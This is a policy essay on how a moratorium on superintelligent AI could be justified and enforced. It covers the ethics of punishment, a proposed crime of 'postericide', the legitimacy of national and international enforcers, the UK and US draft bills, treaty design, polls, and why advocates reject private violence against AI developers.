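Stopping someone and punishing them need different justifications. Health officials may quarantine a traveller with a dangerous infection even though she has done nothing wrong. In the same way, a government could switch off a developer's chips without blaming him. But many people think prison is unjust unless the prisoner deserves it, however many others it might deter.

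Police enforcing a moratorium would catch a developer before any disaster, so he could object that he has hurt nobody. But the law also punishes drunk drivers who get home safely. Two drivers who drink the same amount and take the same road have made the same choice, even if a child steps in front of only one of them. Many countries give a drunk driver a harsher sentence if he kills someone, but hardly anyone thinks a drunk driver who harms nobody should go unpunished.

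McKinnon explains that prosecutors of such offences have to show only that someone did something of a forbidden type, such as driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in his blood. They do not have to show that the driver was about to cause a crash. Legislators choose the limit by looking at how often drivers with different amounts of alcohol in their blood kill people, and by judging how much risk is acceptable. A FLOP limit would work in much the same way, except that legislators would have no equivalent figures for superintelligence. Unlike a drunk driver, a developer who exceeded the limit could therefore have the excuse that he sincerely believed he had endangered nobody, and some experts would agree with him.

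The developer might still deserve some punishment. He knew the law and could have obeyed it, but he chose to rely on his own opinion on a matter that could affect everyone. That is wrong, but much less so than knowingly risking everyone's life, so it seems to deserve something closer to the penalty for running a reactor without a licence than a life sentence. A developer who shared his engineers' fears and carried on regardless would deserve far more.

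McKinnon uses a distinction from the legal philosopher Antony Duff that helps grade these cases. A person attacks others if he acts in order to put them in danger, and endangers them if he knowingly imposes a danger he has no right to impose, ignoring the reasons against it. Nearly all AI developers who broke a moratorium would be endangering people at most. A cult member who built a superintelligence to kill everyone would be attacking them, and most people would think he deserved a heavier sentence for the same training run.

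Multiplying the size of a disaster by its probability is a poor guide to how much punishment someone deserves. A training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people would cause 8,000 deaths on average. Few people would say the developer deserved the same sentence as someone who murdered 8,000 people. The figure helps show why a government should prevent the run, but blame depends more on what the developer knew and intended.

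The penalty someone deserves can therefore differ from the penalty that would deter him. Founders are hard to deter and their staff are easier to deter, so a government might want to threaten junior engineers with long sentences. But a junior engineer usually knows less and decides nothing, so he deserves less punishment. If no one should be punished more than he deserves, the government would have to deter him in other ways, such as a short sentence that he was likely to serve or a ban on working with large AI systems.

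### Postericide

McKinnon would apply the idea of endangerment to humanity as a whole. She proposes an international crime called postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". A prosecutor could bring a charge even if nobody had died, because the crime would consist of creating or worsening what she calls an extinction mechanism, a process that could rapidly reduce the world's population or kill everyone within a short time.

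McKinnon rests her case on people's security rather than on the value of future generations. By security she means reliable access to things like food, health and freedom from violence, now and in the future. People need it to enjoy any of their other rights, and a world near extinction would destroy it. Philosophers have given other reasons for thinking extinction bad, including the loss of future experiences and knowledge, but she doubts that international criminal law exists to protect such things. Her argument makes a crime of postericide easier to defend to someone who cares only about existing people, although she thinks it would protect later generations too.

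Both of her imagined cases concern the climate. In one, an American president who ignores scientific evidence withdraws from the Paris climate agreement, and China follows. The agreement survives but achieves nothing, and the planet warms by about seven degrees. In the other, a company cools the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then collapses in a financial crash, after which temperatures soar. She expects that only states, large companies and similar groups could commit the crime, but international courts try individuals, so prosecutors would have to establish which leaders were responsible.

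Postericide would be the first international crime of endangerment, according to McKinnon, although national laws contain many such crimes. It would also be the first to include recklessness, since all existing international crimes require intention. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower crime called omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, which would cover a terrorist who wanted a superintelligence to kill everyone. Omnicide would not cover a company that hoped to cure cancer and accepted a 10% chance of killing everyone, but postericide might.

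A prosecutor would still have to persuade judges that training a superintelligence could bring humanity close to extinction, and experts disagree about whether it could. As with other laws against recklessness, executives who had openly discussed the danger might also be easier to convict than those who had always dismissed it. A treaty with a fixed limit on training would avoid much of this problem, because the offence would not depend on what the developer believed about extinction.

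McKinnon acknowledges that she has not worked out some questions, including the right punishment and how to attribute a group's conduct to its leaders. She also concedes that creating the new crime might lead powerful people to hide what they were doing and so increase the danger. She accepts that this would be an argument for leaving international law as it is, even if people who deserved punishment escaped it.

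## Who would have the authority to enforce a moratorium?

Someone can enforce a good rule without having any right to. A man who found a forbidden data centre next door and locked its owner in a cellar would be a kidnapper, however dangerous the training run was. Political philosophers call the right to make and enforce rules legitimacy. A government can have legitimacy even if some of its laws are unjust, and an army that is strong enough to impose a moratorium can still lack it.

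### Tests of a legitimate enforcer

The oldest test of authority is consent. John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that governments get their authority from the consent of the people they govern, and that anyone who lives in a country and uses its roads has silently agreed to obey its laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language cannot really choose to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would have to jump into the sea to escape the captain's authority. A developer who dislikes a national ban can move abroad, but a worldwide moratorium would remove that option, so staying in a country could not count as consent.

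Modern theories usually rely more on democratic approval. People who oppose a law may still have to accept it if they had an equal say in choosing the legislators and can vote them out. When Sanders announced his bill, he said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", according to Axios. Americans can do this through elections, but nobody else has a vote on what American companies build or how the United States stops them.

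Elections are also infrequent, so an enforcer has to be accountable between them. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), explain that accountability requires someone to have the right to set standards for the powerful, enough information to judge their conduct, and a way to penalise them. Publishing its decisions would not make an agency accountable if it could ignore every complaint.

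No world electorate exists, so the philosopher Allen Buchanan and Keohane proposed a less demanding test for international bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They think the agreement of states is not enough by itself, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little choice. Their test has five parts:

- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
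- It does not persist in serious injustices, such as violating basic human rights.
- It does more good than any feasible alternative.
- It follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it claims to have.
- It gives outsiders enough information to judge its work, challenge its goals and hold it to account.

An institution can pass this test without being fully just. This makes the test suitable for a moratorium, because governments would have to wait a long time for a perfectly fair world body. The table gives rough judgements of how three possible enforcers fare on the main parts of the test.

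| Question | National agency | US-China coalition | UN body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has agreed to it? | Its own voters, through their legislature | At first two governments, one of them elected | Nearly every state, though many are not democracies |
| Would it work better than the alternatives? | Only partly, if foreign developers continue | Probably, because most leading developers are in the two countries | Yes if the great powers cooperate, hardly at all if they do not |
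| Could outsiders check its work? | Yes, through courts, journalists and legislators, except where evidence is secret | Only if both powers release the inspectors' findings | Probably more easily, because many governments would see the reports |
| Who could overrule it? | Judges and a newly elected government | Nobody, if the two agree | Any of five governments, if the Security Council is in charge |

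The national agency does best on consent and accountability, but it can protect its citizens only from developers within its reach. The coalition can reach more developers but is weaker on consent and accountability. A UN body has the widest membership, but the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, cannot normally bind anyone. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but five states have a veto.

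### How much the UK draft leaves to ministers

A national agency would still have less democratic authority if Parliament handed over most of the decisions. ControlAI's draft UK bill gives many of them to the Home Secretary, who would decide which resources, skills and research goals counted as precursors to superintelligence, what precautions developers had to take, and how large the fine for neglecting them could be. The draft sets no upper limit on that fine.

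Under clause 39, most of her regulations would go through the negative procedure, meaning they would stand unless either House of Parliament voted against them, usually within 40 days. The House of Commons last rejected a regulation this way in 1979. New precursor skills and research goals would need the affirmative procedure, in which both Houses must vote in favour but normally cannot change the wording.

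Even the affirmative procedure seems too weak for adding research goals. After one short debate in each House, a minister could make the intentional pursuit of a new goal punishable by life in prison. A court could strike out a goal that did not make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible, but judges would hesitate to reject a minister's scientific advice. Parliament could keep most of the draft's flexibility by letting ministers add goals provisionally, with a low maximum sentence, until a new Act confirmed them.

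The draft also makes regulation easier to extend than to withdraw. The Home Secretary could add a chip supplier to the official register by sending it a notice with reasons, but would need a vote in both Houses to remove it.

Its best check is the "precautionary assessment". Before making rules on precautions, the Home Secretary would have to tell Parliament which dangers they addressed, how each one would help, and why they restricted no more than necessary. Critics could then challenge the evidence, as Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to do. The draft requires nothing similar for a new research goal, although the penalty is much heavier.

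Under the American bill, officials in the new department would largely decide when the pause ends. Sanders's earlier data-centre bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), leaves that decision to elected legislators, but a minority in the Senate could block it for years.

### Would governments obey their own ban?

The main offences in the UK draft expressly bind the Crown, but Part 4, which contains the inspections, shutdown orders and penalties, has no such provision. British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless it says so or clearly implies it. A secret Ministry of Defence project to build a superintelligence would therefore be illegal, but an inspector might have no right to enter the building.

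One added sentence would close that gap, but the Home Secretary would still be policing her own colleagues. She sits in the same Cabinet as the Defence Secretary and is responsible for MI5, the domestic intelligence service. An inspector who answered to Parliament, as the UK's public spending auditor does, would be better placed to investigate a ministry.

It is less clear whether the American bill would bind military and intelligence projects. Sanders and Casar write in their summary that no "person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, but they do not mention such projects. American courts usually presume that "person" excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" is broader and might include an agency. But Tom's Guide describes the prison terms as applying to certain company decision-makers and "unaffiliated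 individuals", which would exclude a general running a secret laboratory. The Justice Department would also have to prosecute another part of the same administration. The ban would be more effective against the private contractors that such a project would probably need.

Congress has been considering military AI separately. The Senate's draft defence bill would essentially ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also ban using AI to track or profile people in the United States. These rules would limit how the armed forces use AI, but not how powerful a system they may train.

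A government might well want an exemption. Anthropic objected to possible uses of its models in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, ending its contract and telling federal agencies to cut ties with it. Officials who react this way to limits on present models would probably resist a law that stopped them from developing better ones.

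### Monopoly and capture

A moratorium would give its enforcer a monopoly if the enforcer could keep working on AI while everyone else stopped. Suppose a law exempted one intelligence agency for five years. The agency could hire the researchers who had lost their jobs and use the chips that companies could no longer use. By the end it might have a system that nobody outside could match or examine. People who supported the moratorium because they feared an uncontrolled AI would still have that fear, and fewer people would be monitoring the work.

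Scher and colleagues argue that the present race is the greater threat to liberty. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they expect that between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. Their treaty would bar everyone from building one, and they suggest guarding against abuse through limits on domestic powers, shared control between countries and openness. This is a good answer only if the ban also covers the enforcers, because exempting them would produce the concentration of power the treaty is meant to prevent.

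Even under equal rules, the United States and China could break the treaty more easily than other countries, because they would keep large stocks of chips under supervision. If one of them expelled the inspectors and used a million H100s at half speed, it could do 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the treaty's upper limit, in about 12 days. A country with 1,000 chips would need 32 years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the chips still exist, a country might break out of the treaty too quickly for others to respond. They estimate that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Dismantling them would be safer and fairer to small states, but everyone would lose most existing AI services.

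Ending the halt could also create a monopoly. Scher and colleagues suggest a cautious AI project under global monitoring as one condition for lifting the restrictions. Whoever chose its staff and goals would have enormous power, so states would need to settle those questions before signing, while they could still refuse.

Large companies might also shape the rules in their own favour. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and use it to keep out competitors. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. For example, a 500-page charter application could deter a start-up while being only a small burden for Google.

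The pause in the American bill would probably do the opposite, since halting the largest developers would let smaller ones catch up. The danger would come later, when the department decided which companies received charters. Barrett reports that chartered companies would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. The department would then depend less on what companies chose to tell it. It would also need to pay well enough to hire its own experts, and to stop them from moving straight to a company they had regulated.

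According to Barrett, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council in September that they were willing to slow down and asked for global safety rules. A company in the lead can gain from a rule that freezes everyone's position, but it may also be sincere. A regulator can test this by offering rules that burden the leader more than its rivals.

### Safeguards against abuse

A company that received a shutdown order under the UK draft could seek judicial review. This remedy is limited, because the judge mainly decides whether the minister acted lawfully and reasonably, and judges give ministers considerable freedom on national security. They can still rule against the government, as the House of Lords did in *A v Home Secretary* (2004), when it decided eight to one that holding foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial violated human rights. Parliament then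 replaced the power.

Requiring a judge's approval in advance would protect companies better. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister normally needs a judge's approval before authorising the interception of someone's messages, though in an urgent case the approval can come up to three working days later. Parliament could apply the same rule to AI shutdown orders. Inspectors could cut the power to a dangerous training run at once, and the order would lapse if a judge with access to the secret evidence did not confirm it.

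Expiry dates are less reliable than they look. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. It was supposed to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law, the Terrorism Act 2000, took over. Renewal votes tend to be easy to win because politicians don't want to have voted against a power just before a disaster.

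If the moratorium had a fixed end date, developers would also know when to have their chips ready. Neither the ban nor the powers in the UK draft have an expiry date. Parliament could leave the ban in force but make the powers and the list of forbidden research goals lapse every two years unless both Houses renewed them after reading an independent report.

Inspectors are more independent if the minister who orders an inspection cannot dismiss them for finding nothing. Clause 31 would let the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority, whose inspectors could have this protection, but she could still use the same powers herself. An outside expert with security clearance could also check the government's secret tests of AI systems and tell the court whether they were sound.

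Published reasons help people who are not party to a dispute. Under the draft, the Home Secretary has to explain an order to Parliament only when she renews an emergency direction. She could also publish a short version of every order a few months later, leaving out anything that would help someone build a dangerous system.

The draft provides no compensation for mistakes. Suppose the Home Secretary wrongly closed a lawful business with 1,000 chips for six months, and the chips would have rented for $2 an hour each. The owner would lose about $8.8 million, enough to bankrupt a small company. Paying for such losses would cost the state little and would give ministers a reason to check their evidence. Compensating every developer for lost profits would cost much more and is harder to justify, since governments do not usually pay companies to stop endangering people. But a firm that bought chips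 for a use that was legal at the time might have a fair claim to part of their price.

### States that never agreed

Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China would start as the only members of the council in charge, though it could add others later. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to persuade nearly all others to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions where that fails. About a fifth of the world's people live in the United States or China. The rest would face rules that those two governments had written, and a country that signed only to avoid sanctions would hardly have agreed freely.

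The obvious precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only five of its members have nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and in Article VI all members agree to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. More than half a century later, the five still have their weapons. India never joined, and shortly after it tested five nuclear devices in 1998, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh attacked the arrangement in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

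States without nuclear weapons also lost their best chance to bargain in 1995, when members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which originally ran for 25 years, extended it indefinitely. They did so on promises of faster disarmament that the nuclear powers largely failed to keep. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Governments asked to accept an AI moratorium would remember this and might insist that it come up for regular renewal.

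The MIRI draft's ban covers the great powers too, so its two classes of states differ in power but not in what they may build. Brazil and China would have to obey the same training limit, but only China could veto an inspection of its own data centres.

Supporters reply that every state bears the risk. If a company in one country builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, it will kill people in Kenya and Peru, whose governments never agreed to the project either. Leaving each country free to decide therefore lets the government most willing to take that risk impose it on everyone else without their consent.

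This is a strong argument for stopping a dangerous project in a country that has not signed, but a poor one for letting two governments run the system, because people who share a danger have a claim to a say in how to deal with it. The objection therefore applies mostly to the council and much less to the ban.

Sharing power would do more to address poorer countries' objections to the coalition's authority than sharing benefits would. A poor country might welcome cheap use of the coalition's data centres, but the coalition would gain influence over it by being able to withdraw the service. The ozone treaty offers a better model. Seven richer countries and seven poorer ones govern the fund that helps poorer members comply, and neither group can outvote the other. An AI council could decide budgets, benefits and changes to the limits in the same way, while inspectors kept the authority to act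 quickly. The United States and China would probably object to losing their vetoes, and without those two countries the council would have little power to enforce a moratorium.

Buchanan and Keohane suggested another way to restrain powerful states in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). A government that wanted to attack before a threat was imminent would first have to make its case to an international body and accept an impartial investigation after the attack. It would face penalties if its evidence proved false, and governments that had blocked a justified attack would also have to answer for that. Independent review would improve considerably on the MIRI treaty, which lets either founding power veto criticism of its own attacks.

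### What polls show

Recent polls suggest that many people would accept slower AI development, and some would accept a ban. Most of the poll questions concern the goal, not how a government would achieve it.

| Poll | Sample and date | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, for the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 US adults, April and May 2025 | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly |
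| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September and October 2025 | 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed |
| YouGov, for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | 60% favoured a law against developing AI smarter than humans |
| AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute | US adults, 2026 | 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year before |

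The Gallup result is evidence of support for regulation, which is much milder than a moratorium. It is still useful because its sponsor, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, wants the United States to win the AI competition and had no obvious reason to want this answer. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI both campaign for a prohibition. The institute's 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe, so it is better evidence of support for a moratorium than for a ban.

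The 2026 poll reported by the Los Angeles Times concerns pollution, water and electricity. Someone may object to a data centre for those reasons without having an opinion on superintelligence. The growing worry could help a bill pass, but it isn't evidence that voters accept the case for it.

None of these questions covered whether engineers should go to prison or whether a country should bomb a foreign data centre. Support for a goal often falls when people hear what it involves, so a ban with 60% support could easily lose its majority if it carried life sentences. Pollsters could test this better by asking one group about the ban alone and other groups about the same ban enforced with a fine, a prison term or an air strike. If support fell sharply only for the air strike, a government could claim public backing for domestic enforcement but would have to argue for military force separately.

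### The American, British and Chinese governments

None of the three governments currently wants a moratorium. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, Roll Call reported. His administration prefers voluntary arrangements. In June he signed an order creating a process for developers to voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

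Some American politicians want something in between. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that leaders could do the same now.

The British government said in September that a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Sobel wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he writes that more than 125 parliamentarians have joined a coalition that calls superintelligence a security threat and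 supports binding regulation of the most powerful AI. This suggests concern in Parliament, but not necessarily support for his proposed ban.

China says more about international rules than the United States does. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have an equal say. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wants to base in Shanghai. Neither proposal includes a halt. A coalition that denied chips to outsiders would look much like the exclusive groups China opposes, unless China helped to lead it.

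Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September, and Reuters reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on it. Such talks could lead to the first step in the staged plan that Scher and colleagues suggest, which begins with openness and trust-building measures. The two countries are far from agreeing on who could order a data centre to close.

### Why advocates reject private violence

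With governments so reluctant, a few people might decide to stop AI developers themselves. Wired reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. The group said he had renounced nonviolence and that it had alerted the police. PauseAI, another protest group, requires its members to act lawfully and peacefully. Yudkowsky, who would have states bomb illegal data centres as a last resort, also rejects attacks by individuals.

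His critics find this inconsistent. If a training run might kill everyone, they ask, why should it matter whether a soldier or a private citizen stops it? One reason is legitimacy. A soldier enforcing a treaty acts on a public rule that developers could have read and obeyed, and other people can check the evidence and punish him if he exceeds his orders. A private citizen with a firebomb makes the rule and judges the case alone, and he may attack the wrong building. If his sincerity were enough to justify him, it would also justify someone who attacked safety campaigners because he believed they were delaying a cure for cancer.

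Private violence would also fail to halt AI development. An attack on one company would leave its rivals working and its models intact. Developers would become more secretive, and researchers who might have reported a dangerous project would fear being linked to terrorists. A moratorium needs governments that trust one another enough to admit inspectors, and attacks on offices or engineers would not create that trust.
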